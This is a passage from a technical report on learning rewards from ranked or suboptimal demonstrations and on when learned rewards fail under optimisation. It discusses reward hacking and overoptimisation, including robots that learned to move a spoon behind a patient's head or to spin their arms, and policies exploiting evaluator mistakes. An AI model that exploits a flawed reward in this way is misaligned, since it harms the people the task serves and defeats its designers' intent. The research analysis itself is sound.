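That comparison shows which of the two doors has the higher reward, but not by how much. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.01 also satisfy it, and the error at the stairwell would still be almost 100. In principle, the size of the difference can be inferred from how often judges choose the worse option. But under the Bradley–Terry model a difference of 10 already produces only one wrong answer in about 22,000, so no realistic number of comparisons would distinguish −10 from −100. A comparison that involves a trade-off would be more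 informative. If a judge prefers staying in the cupboard to an attempt with fifty dockings and one fall, and we ignore discounting, the reward for the fall must be below −50.

The expert in Proposition 1 is already optimal, so the robot cannot outperform it, and the example shows only how comparisons help a robot cope with new situations. Suppose instead that the demonstrators used only the cupboard and the stairwell. Ranking the cupboard above the stairwell gives no information about the dock. To outperform these demonstrators, the robot needs either a comparison that includes the dock or a feature, such as distance to the charger, that relates the dock to the places they used.

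Demonstrations from a changed environment can also supply this missing information. If the dock had been locked, the expert would have gone to the cupboard, revealing her second choice. Brown and colleagues cite a proof by Amin and Singh that a logarithmic number of demonstrations is enough to resolve the ambiguity, if the demonstrations come from environments in which actions have different effects.

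Castro and colleagues tested the value of bad examples on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows are worth more than odd rows, though the optimal policy's behavior doesn't show this. Their method received demonstrations from four ranks of demonstrators, from the optimal policy down to one that walked left along the odd rows, and looked for a reward that separated the ranks by wide margins. It learned to prefer even rows, while Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which received only the expert's demonstrations, did not, and its policies performed at least 20% worse. The evidence is thin. A conference rejected the paper in 2011, and Castro posted it almost unchanged eight years later with a note that he wouldn't submit it for review in that form.

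### Comparisons as cuts

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, preferring attempt A to attempt B means that w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0. The weights w that satisfy this inequality form a *half-space*, which lies on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The comparison rules out all other weights.

Suppose the reward has two features, speed and smoothness, with weights w₁ and w₂, and three attempts have feature counts of (3, 1) for A, (1, 2) for B and (2, 2) for C. If a judge prefers A to B, then 2w₁ > w₂. If the judge also prefers C to A, then w₂ > w₁. Only weights with w₁ < w₂ < 2w₁ fit both answers. They form a wedge of about 18 degrees out of 360, so two comparisons have ruled out about 95% of the possible directions for the weights. Asking the judge to compare C with B would add nothing, because the first two answers already imply that w₁ > 0 and therefore that C is preferred.

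In any consistent ranking, the comparisons between neighbours imply all the others. Twelve ranked demonstrations contain 66 pairs, but 11 of those comparisons imply the other 55. Judging the extra pairs is useful only when judges make mistakes, because it gives the learner a chance to detect those mistakes.

An optimal demonstration implies that one policy is at least as good as every alternative, so it is also a set of comparisons. Brown and colleagues use this fact to prove their Proposition 2. They define *reward ambiguity* as the volume of the set of weight vectors w that remain possible, with the length of w capped at 1 to keep the volume finite. A complete ranking of all policies includes the comparisons implied by the optimal policy and adds comparisons among the rest, so it can't leave more ambiguity than the optimal policy does alone.

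Proposition 2 is weaker than it sounds. The learner with the ranking receives everything the other learner does, plus information that the proposition allows to be worthless. The proposition also doesn't cover the case that matters for beating a demonstrator, where someone has ranked a few mediocre attempts and nobody has seen the optimal policy. One comparison between two poor routes removes half the space, but an optimal demonstration may remove far more.

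### Do seven comparisons remove 99% of the ambiguity?

Brown and colleagues state in Corollary 1 that log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) random comparisons are enough to reduce the ambiguity by x%. For a 99% reduction, the formula gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6, so seven comparisons should be enough.

The derivation assumes that the features can express the true reward, that every comparison is correct, and that the pairs are drawn at random from all possible attempts in the environment. It also assumes a finite list of candidate rewards, nearly all of them wrong, where each comparison contradicts half the list and every wrong reward is equally likely to be ruled out. Each comparison then halves the list on average, so seven comparisons leave 1/128 of it, or 0.8%. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample such comparisons in practice, and they instead generate rankings automatically by adding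 noise to a cloned policy.

A reward that is nearly right disagrees with the true reward about very few pairs, so most comparisons don't rule it out. The assumption that every wrong reward is equally likely to be ruled out is therefore false. Suppose that all directions are equally likely, both for the candidate weights and for the differences between attempts. A candidate at an angle of θ degrees from the true weights then survives a random comparison with probability 1 − θ/180. With two features, the average share of candidates that survive k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave 12.5%, and reaching 1% takes 99. With 100 features, almost every candidate is close to 90 degrees from the true weights, so each comparison rules out about half of those left, and the corollary is roughly right.

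However, in 100 dimensions, cutting the volume by 99% narrows the set very little. Volume grows with the 100th power of the radius, so a set of the same shape with 1% of the volume has 0.01^(1/100), or about 0.955, of the original radius, a reduction of only about 4.5%. Halving the radius would require halving the volume a hundred times.

Even this is too optimistic, because cuts through the origin don't preserve the shape. Seven comparisons constrain at most seven directions and leave the weights free to vary in the other 93, so the rewards that fit the comparisons include pairs that are almost exact opposites. Under the same assumption about directions, a reward drawn at random from those that fit is on average about 87 degrees from the true weights, compared with 90 degrees for a blind guess.

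To meet the bound in the last section, a learner needs a small error, which a small volume doesn't guarantee. But well-chosen comparisons can do much better than random ones, particularly if only a few features matter and the attempts differ in those features.

### Ranked mediocre demonstrations against optimal ones

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, ran the test that Proposition 2 leaves out. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses the Bradley–Terry model to infer how probable each reward is from a set of comparisons, and keeps a large sample of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. In randomly generated grid worlds with few reward features, they compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL), which does the same from demonstrations, assuming that demonstrators are more likely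 to choose better actions.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Ranked suboptimal demonstrations for Bayesian REX, as many optimal ones for Bayesian IRL | With more than five, about equal; Bayesian REX occasionally better |
| Ranked suboptimal demonstrations for both | Bayesian REX always significantly better |
| Optimal demonstrations for both | With more than five, Bayesian IRL significantly better; with five or fewer, nearly equal |

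In the second test, Brown, Coleman and colleagues used a version of Bayesian IRL that accepts labels, and they marked the top of the ranking as good and the bottom as bad, but it still did worse than Bayesian REX. In the third, there was no ranking for Bayesian REX to use, so they generated random behaviour and labelled it worse than the demonstrations.

The first result is good evidence that a ranking can make up for mediocre demonstrations, at least when the reward is simple. But the test changed both the algorithm and the data, and each algorithm did best on the data it was designed for. One learner also had more information, because it received the ranking as well as the demonstrations. The accuracy of the ranking matters too, and in the paper's Atari experiments the comparisons came from the true game score, so they contained none of the mistakes that people would make.

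Learning from comparisons can also be faster. Bayesian REX produced 100,000 plausible rewards for an Atari game in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours to produce one, because it has to train an agent on each candidate reward before evaluating it.

The sample of rewards also shows what a ranking leaves uncertain. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the best of the twelve ranked demonstrations scored 32. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but its predicted return varied widely across the plausible rewards, averaging 98 and falling to −370 or lower under one in twenty of them. A policy that never releases the ball and scores nothing had an average predicted return of 41, higher than the 14 predicted for a policy with a true score of 41.

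Brown, Coleman and colleagues then added one attempt by the strong policy to the top of the ranking and one by the idle policy to the bottom. The predicted average changed to 607 for the strong policy and −5 for the idle policy, and the pessimistic figure for the strong policy rose from −370 to 289. The original 66 comparisons all involved low-scoring play, so they contained little evidence about either policy.

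### Declaring how suboptimal each demonstrator is

A ranking says who did better, but not how far the best demonstrator is from ideal. The suboptimality limits in Kim and colleagues' method supply that second kind of information. If demonstrator k has a declared limit of ε_k, a reward r survives only if

r·(d − d_k) ≤ ε_k for every possible d.

Here d_k and d are the visiting frequencies of demonstrator k and of any other policy. Each condition is again a half-space, but ε_k moves its boundary away from the origin. Adding a demonstrator adds conditions, so the set of rewards that satisfy all of them can shrink but not grow.

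Theorems 3.6 and 3.7, the guarantees from the last section, both assume that the declared limits are true. As a numerical example of Theorem 3.6, suppose the visiting frequencies of some blend of demonstrators differ from the ideal ones by a total of 0.1, and the limits average 0.05 in the same blend. Then the ideal policy is at most 0.15 short of optimal under every surviving reward.

Theorem 3.7 explains how poor demonstrators can be enough. Take a wrong reward, under which the ideal policy falls short of optimal by more than δ, and a correct one, under which the ideal policy is optimal. The demonstrator's loss under the wrong reward is the sum of three quantities:

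- the ideal policy's loss under the wrong reward, which is more than δ
- the change in the ideal policy's lead over the demonstrator when the wrong reward replaces the correct one
- the demonstrator's loss under the correct reward

If the lead doesn't shrink and the demonstrator's loss under the correct reward is within δ of the declared limit, the total exceeds the limit and the wrong reward is ruled out. For example, suppose the limit is 0.30 and δ is 0.05. If the ideal policy loses 0.10 under the wrong reward and the demonstrator loses 0.27 under the correct one, the total is at least 0.37, which is over the limit. When some demonstrator rules out every badly wrong reward this way, the ideal policy is within δ of optimal under all the remaining rewards.

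The demonstrators can all perform poorly, but the limits have to be almost exact. If a cautious supervisor had declared a limit of 0.50 instead of 0.30, a wrong reward with a total of 0.37 would not have been ruled out. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance.

### Can a ranking stay wrong?

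Kim and colleagues claim in Proposition 3.9 that a ranking-based estimate can stay wrong, and their example can be restated with the three doors. One demonstrator always takes the dock, two take the cupboard 99% of the time and the dock otherwise, and a fourth always takes the stairwell. Judges prefer each of the first three to the fourth. The rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a higher reward for one door leaves less for the others. Two of the three preferred demonstrators mostly take the cupboard, so the best fit under the Bradley–Terry model gives the cupboard a reward of 1 and the dock 0.

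The example depends on a missing comparison, because nobody compares the dock user with the cupboard users. If judges also prefer the dock user to each of them, the same fitting procedure assigns all the reward to the dock. Kim and colleagues' own method solves an easier problem here because its input includes a limit of zero for the dock user, which amounts to specifying that this demonstrator is perfect. The proposition doesn't show that a complete ranking fails, but it does identify a danger with incomplete sets of comparisons, where a common but uninformative comparison can outweigh a rare and important one.

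### Tests on a grid and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that teleport the agent to another square. In one set of tests, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all. In the other set, each demonstrator knew only one portal. They compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt), which fits a reward that makes the recorded behaviour likely. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

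| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Kim and colleagues | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Kim and colleagues | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The one-portal result is more impressive because twenty poor demonstrators together nearly identified a suitable reward, as Theorem 3.7 predicts. MaxEnt hardly improved because it treats frequent behaviour as good, and most of the demonstrated behaviour was bad.

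These numbers don't show whether declared limits work better than comparisons. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking-based method, saying it did worse than the other two and needs a strict order among demonstrators, but they give no figures for it. Demonstrators with one portal each may have no such order, but a judge could still compare their individual attempts. The measure is also easy to satisfy, since a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the learned reward to compare its return with the demonstrators'.

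The language-model test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and arithmetic questions that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the other four. After training, the researchers checked how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With MaxEnt, it did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. With Kim and colleagues' method, it did so 64% of the time with one demonstrator and only 75% with all five, even though the five together had shown the correct use of every tool.

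Kim and colleagues' method also relies on a comparison. To avoid a constant reward, it chooses the surviving reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy, which Kim and colleagues assume is much worse. In the language-model test, the baseline was an answer with a placeholder for every tool. They also show how to add known differences between demonstrators as further constraints. If demonstrator A beats B by at least 0.1 and B beats C by at least 0.2, then the best and worst policies differ by at least 0.3 under every surviving reward. This rules out the constant reward without a baseline.

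## How accurate the learned reward must be, and by which measure

The condition for beating the demonstrator depends on the largest reward error in any state. Nobody can compute that error outside toy problems, because doing so requires knowing the true reward in every state. Researchers report other measures of accuracy instead, and a learned reward can score well on one of them and badly on another.

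### Four measures

| Measure | What it compares | Attempts it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | True and learned reward in each state | All states, including ones that no policy visits |
| Pairwise accuracy | Which of two attempts each reward puts higher | Pairs in a test set |
| Correlation | True and learned returns | Whatever attempts the experimenter collects |
| Regret | The best achievable true return and the trained policy's true return | The attempts that those two policies make |

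*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons that the learned reward predicts correctly. *Regret* is the true return that the learner loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. A learner beats the average demonstration exactly when its regret is smaller than the demonstrator gap. However, experimenters can measure regret only after training the policy, and only if they have the true reward. The other three measures are useful to the extent that they predict regret.

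Accuracy and correlation are averages over particular attempts, usually ones recorded before training began. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that a high correlation on those attempts guarantees little about other situations. If the true reward can take any form, it can be arbitrarily low in situations that the recorded policy never reaches, without lowering the correlation on the recorded attempts.

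### Five answers

Suppose a chatbot can give five answers to a question, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. One learned reward ranks the worst answer first and keeps the other four in the right order. Of the ten possible pairs, it gets the four that include the worst answer wrong and the other six right. A second learned reward ranks the best answer first and reverses the other four, so only the four pairs that include the best answer are in the right order.

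| | Worst on top, rest in order | Best on top, rest reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scores of the answers worth 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 4 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Correlation with the true reward | 0 | 0 |
| Largest error | 4 | 3 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

A policy that optimises the reward with 60% accuracy always gives the worst answer, so it does worse than a demonstrator who answers at random, who would average 2. Optimising the reward with 40% accuracy produces a policy that always gives the best answer.

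The damage depends on how hard the policy optimises. In *best-of-n sampling*, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If the five answers are equally likely and no answer is drawn twice, the average true reward changes with n as follows.

| Answers generated | Worst on top, rest in order | Best on top, rest reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
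| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.0 |

If a learned reward ranks a hundred answers worth 0 to 99 correctly except that it puts the worst on top, it misorders only 2% of the pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. The average true reward under best-of-n sampling is then n(100 − n)/(n + 1). It starts at 49.5, rises to 81.9 at n = 9, drops below its starting value at n = 50, and reaches zero at n = 100, where every answer is considered and the worst is always chosen. The usefulness of this reward therefore depends on how many answers it is used to choose among, even though its accuracy stays the same.

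### Low average error, high regret

Engineers train a reward by minimising its average error over the training data, but this average can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. Suppose a robot patrols a corridor where the true reward is 1 per step, beside a room where it is 0. Only one in 10,000 training states is in the room. If the learned reward is correct in the corridor but is 10 in the room, its average error is just 0.001. A robot that optimises this reward goes into the room and stays there, so its true return at γ = 0.9 is 0 instead of 10, ignoring the walk there. Testing the reward on more data from the same source wouldn't help much, because the room would be just as rare in that data.

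A low enough average error does guarantee low regret, provided that the data cover every state. If each state makes up at least a share p of the data and the average error is ε, then no state can have an error above ε/p, because that state alone would push the average above ε. Putting this into the cleaner bound from earlier in the report gives

regret ≤ optimisation shortfall + 2ε / (p(1 − γ)).

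For the patrolling robot, p is 1/10,000, so guaranteeing a regret below 1 with perfect optimisation requires an average error below 0.000005. The required error shrinks with the share of the rarest state. In a task with a million states, that share is at most a millionth. So for any fixed average error above zero, there is a task and a dataset on which the regret is still large.

Making a reward that stays safe no matter how much it is optimised is even harder. A learned reward is *unhackable* if a policy change that raises the learned return never lowers the true one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite a 2022 result by Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, this holds only if the learned and true rewards rank all policies in the same order.

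### Robots with accurate rewards and bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that learned rewards with high accuracy still led to large regret in three simulated robot tasks. The tasks were touching a target with a robot arm (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth (Feeding), and scratching a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, made it act at random to varying degrees, and used the true reward to compare the resulting attempts. They fitted a neural network to 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 more from 60 unseen attempts. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

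| Task | Test accuracy | True return: learned reward / true reward | Success rate: learned reward / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

These results come from training on the wrong objective, not from poor optimisation. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more *learned* reward than its rival, for example 45.0 against 3.4 on Reacher.

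In Feeding, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of a short distance between them. Both shrink as the spoon approaches from the front, but past the mouth the signed difference turns negative and keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In Reacher, the recorded states with fast-moving joints happened to have slightly higher true rewards, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed greatly improved the Reacher policy but didn't fix Feeding, because the task needed the misleading input.

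Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of flawed judge. With two of them, the learned reward's test accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the resulting policies were far worse. They also measured the *EPIC distance* between learned and true rewards, which ignores differences in scale and shaping but has to be computed over a chosen set of states. Rewards learned from flawed judges were closer to the true reward than those learned from a perfect judge over the states in the comparisons, but further from it over the states the robot visited during training.

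By contrast, Huo and colleagues' reward for the Hopper robot did badly when they tested it on good behaviour, but it still trained a policy far better than the clone.

### Where the true reward peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the true reward rises and then falls as a language model optimises a learned one, a fall they call *overoptimisation*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and kept a tenth for testing. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the policy's gold score.

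They measured how far the policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the original policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

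The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the damage that builds up later, and their values differ by method. The original policy was trained to imitate human demonstrations, and the researchers shifted the scores so that its average score was zero. A positive R therefore means that the optimised policy scores higher than the original under the gold reward.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n sampling peaks at d = α/2β with a score of α²/4β, and returns to the clone's level at d = α/β. (One of the paper's captions mistakenly gives α/2β, the location of the peak, as the highest score.) Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the clone's level at about 2.7 times that distance.

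With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5 with a score of 1.25. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which results from picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Halving β doubles both the score and the distance at the peak, but reaching it would then take about 200 billion answers per question, so an engineer using best-of-n sampling would never get there. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as reward models got larger. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

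Random errors alone would not make the true reward peak and then fall. If the learned reward equals the true reward X plus independent, normally distributed noise Z, then a share Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. This share is the square of the correlation between the two rewards, so at a correlation of 0.7 about half of the gain is real, and the true reward keeps rising as long as the learned one does. The fall must come from errors that grow in the answers optimisation favours. For example, a reward model may learn from short answers that longer is better, and apply this to answers that are already too long. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to be the main cause of β.

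They also suspected that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. The result gives some support for relying on test scores. But the test comparisons came from the same policy and the same gold reward as the training data, and the study can't detect faults that human judges would overlook.

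*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits results from methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one, using a model in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the learner has M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, and the KL divergence is at most K, then no method can improve on the original policy by more than

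σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The ceiling is at most 3.9σ when pM = 1,000 and at most 5.4σ when pM = 1,000,000, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. When pM = 1,000, letting the KL divergence exceed 7.6 can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. This fit is more persuasive than the derivation, because in the theoretical model a comparison gives no information about answers that weren't compared, whereas real reward models routinely generalise to new answers.

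### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward can also rank everything correctly and still leave a large optimisation shortfall. Suppose a reward scores the five answers, from worst to best, as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 4, and the policy gives the best answer once in a thousand attempts and otherwise gives the other four with equal probability. Best-of-n sampling with this reward still picks the best answer sampled. Reinforcement learning does poorly because it makes answers with above-average scores more probable, and here nearly all the sampled answers have almost the same score.

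Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* with *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's answers. In the example it is about 0.016, compared with 1.25 under the true reward. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

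They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that improves the policy arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate reward gives one good answer a very high score and ranks nearly all the other pairs of answers in the wrong order, much like the second reward in the five-answer example. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every answer, which no real language model has.

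In their main experiment, they used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated another reward model as the true reward. They fitted learned rewards to comparisons of the model's own answers, answers from a public dataset, or a mixture of the two. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order.

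| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned rewards even worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than the one trained on the true reward, and some can get worse. The advantage of an inaccurate reward is therefore speed, which matters because developers usually stop after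 a few passes to avoid overoptimisation.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a mixture of variance and accuracy, but a negative correlation with accuracy alone. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the experiment had only a handful of rewards, one of them designed to be accurate and slow. High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce a matching gain in true reward.

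### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones do. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer factual questions. Their reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and they used versions saved at different stages of training. In each task, the best language model came from a moderately accurate reward model.

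The evidence is weak. The accuracy of the reward models ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness, so a "highly accurate" model could be wrong about three times in ten. The separate reward models that judged the policies were 78%, 70% and 71% accurate, only about one percentage point better than the best models under test, so a policy could have scored well by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Chance alone would also usually make a moderately accurate reward model the best teacher, because there are many of them and only one most accurate model. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Reward variance might also explain the relevance results, where the best teacher gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate model. For factuality,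 though, the best teacher's rewards varied less.

### Do benchmark scores predict the policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark of ranked answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces one, concludes that its scores are a good guide for best-of-n sampling, but that for reinforcement learning a good score is necessary but not sufficient. This makes sense because best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers the original policy already gives, while reinforcement learning can move the policy toward answers unlike any in the benchmark.

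The same contrast appears in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). Three ways of training a reward model gave similar results under best-of-n sampling, but two of them led to policies that deteriorated quickly during reinforcement learning. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models scored comparably on three benchmarks, and each was used to train a copy of the same policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, code and instruction-following. The other collapsed.

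*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on its benchmark with how they ranked by the quality of the policies they produced. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while two other benchmarks reached at most 0.14. Even the best of the three benchmarks was therefore a poor way to choose between reward models.

A reward model's size may be more informative than its benchmark score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that its largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, trained the best chat policy. Training with its 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise scores by making answers longer. Benchmark scores generally tracked reward model quality, but a higher score didn't always mean a better policy.

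The most detailed study so far is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), on creative writing. The gold reward was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. Smaller models were trained as judges to reproduce its choices. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were more accurate than those that gave only a choice. Each judge then compared pairs of stories written by a policy, which was trained on the judge's choices.

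In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating under the gold reward, even though that judge was less accurate. The average difference was 126 Elo points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about two comparisons in three. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were already bigger than the policy.

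Raychev and colleagues list several reasons for caution. In three of the eight settings, the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the study can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold reward is a verdict-only model from the same family, which may have given verdict-only judges an advantage. When the researchers used a different model to compare the resulting stories, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side's peak began with the same line. The study is good evidence that accuracy on old stories didn't predict the gold rating of new ones, but not that the higher-rated policies wrote better stories.

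### Comparing the new policy's own attempts

When a reward fails because the policy has moved away from the attempts in the training data, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's current behavior, as Christiano and colleagues did while their agents trained. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many comparisons this can save. It defines a *coverage* number C, which is large when the sampled answers contain little of the variation that matters in the target policy's answers. To get within ε of the target, a learner that sees only comparisons of the original policy's answers needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε². A learner that resamples from its latest policy after each round needs a number proportional to C·ln(1/ε). For ε = 0.01, these are 10,000C and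 about 4.6C, ignoring constants. The theory assumes a reward that is linear in known features, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model, and batches large enough for the first update to help.

Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their fitted curve. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds. They tested neither assumption.

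Both calculations need comparisons from someone who knows the true reward. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the policy kept producing new stories. By the end of training, the policies' gold ratings had fallen an average of 60 points from their peaks with verdict-only judges and 130 points with reasoning judges.

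## Which kinds of suboptimal demonstration leave room for improvement

No learner can beat an optimal demonstrator. To beat a suboptimal one, the learner's loss from reward error and imperfect optimisation must be smaller than the demonstrator's gap from optimal performance.

The reason a demonstrator falls short determines what a learner needs to close the gap. Suppose four people each steer the charging robot. The direct route still has a return of 6.2 and a five-step detour still has a return of 3.1, but there are now two such detours, one to the left of a junction and one to the right.

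- The *careless* operator aims for the direct route, but one time in five her hand slips and the robot goes left or right at random.
- The *habitual* operator always turns left because he has never thought of going straight on.
- The *clumsy* operator knows that straight on is best, but that route goes through a narrow doorway. She can't steer through it reliably, so she turns left.
- The *misinformed* operator turns left because he wrongly believes that the robot should stay off the floor of the direct corridor.

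| Operator | Average return | Clone that always takes the most common action | Policy trained on the operator's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Habitual | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Clumsy | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Misinformed | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The last column assumes that the operators compare clips that include the direct route, and that the learner fits their answers and optimises the result without error. The habitual, clumsy and misinformed operators make identical recordings, so you can't tell from the recordings alone whether comparisons would help.

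### Slips

A perfect clone of the careless operator goes straight on 80% of the time, left 10% and right 10%, so it also averages 5.6. Sampling the clone's actions at a lower *temperature* improves on this without any preference comparisons. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the three numbers before rescaling are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, so the clone goes straight on 97% of the time. On a route with three such junctions, the share of attempts without a wrong turn rises from 51% at τ = 1 to 91% at τ = 0.5. It approaches 100% as τ approaches zero, because the clone then almost always goes straight on.

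*Transcendence* proves when a clone can outperform its best demonstrator. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have recorded any given situation, a perfect clone's action probabilities are the average of theirs. Its expected reward is then also the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's. Sampling from the clone at a lower temperature removes this limit when a single demonstrator acts at random a fixed share of the time and optimally otherwise, or when each demonstrator in a group knows a different part of the task and guesses on the rest.

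For example, suppose ten operators each know the way at a different one of ten junctions and pick one of four directions at random at the other nine. Each operator is right 32.5% of the time. At any junction, the right direction appears in 32.5% of the recordings and each wrong direction in only 22.5%. A clone that takes the most common action is therefore right at all ten junctions.

### Chess models trained on weak players

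To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 50 million parameters to continue the written records of chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and a third from those up to 1500. The models never received the rules, the board position or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

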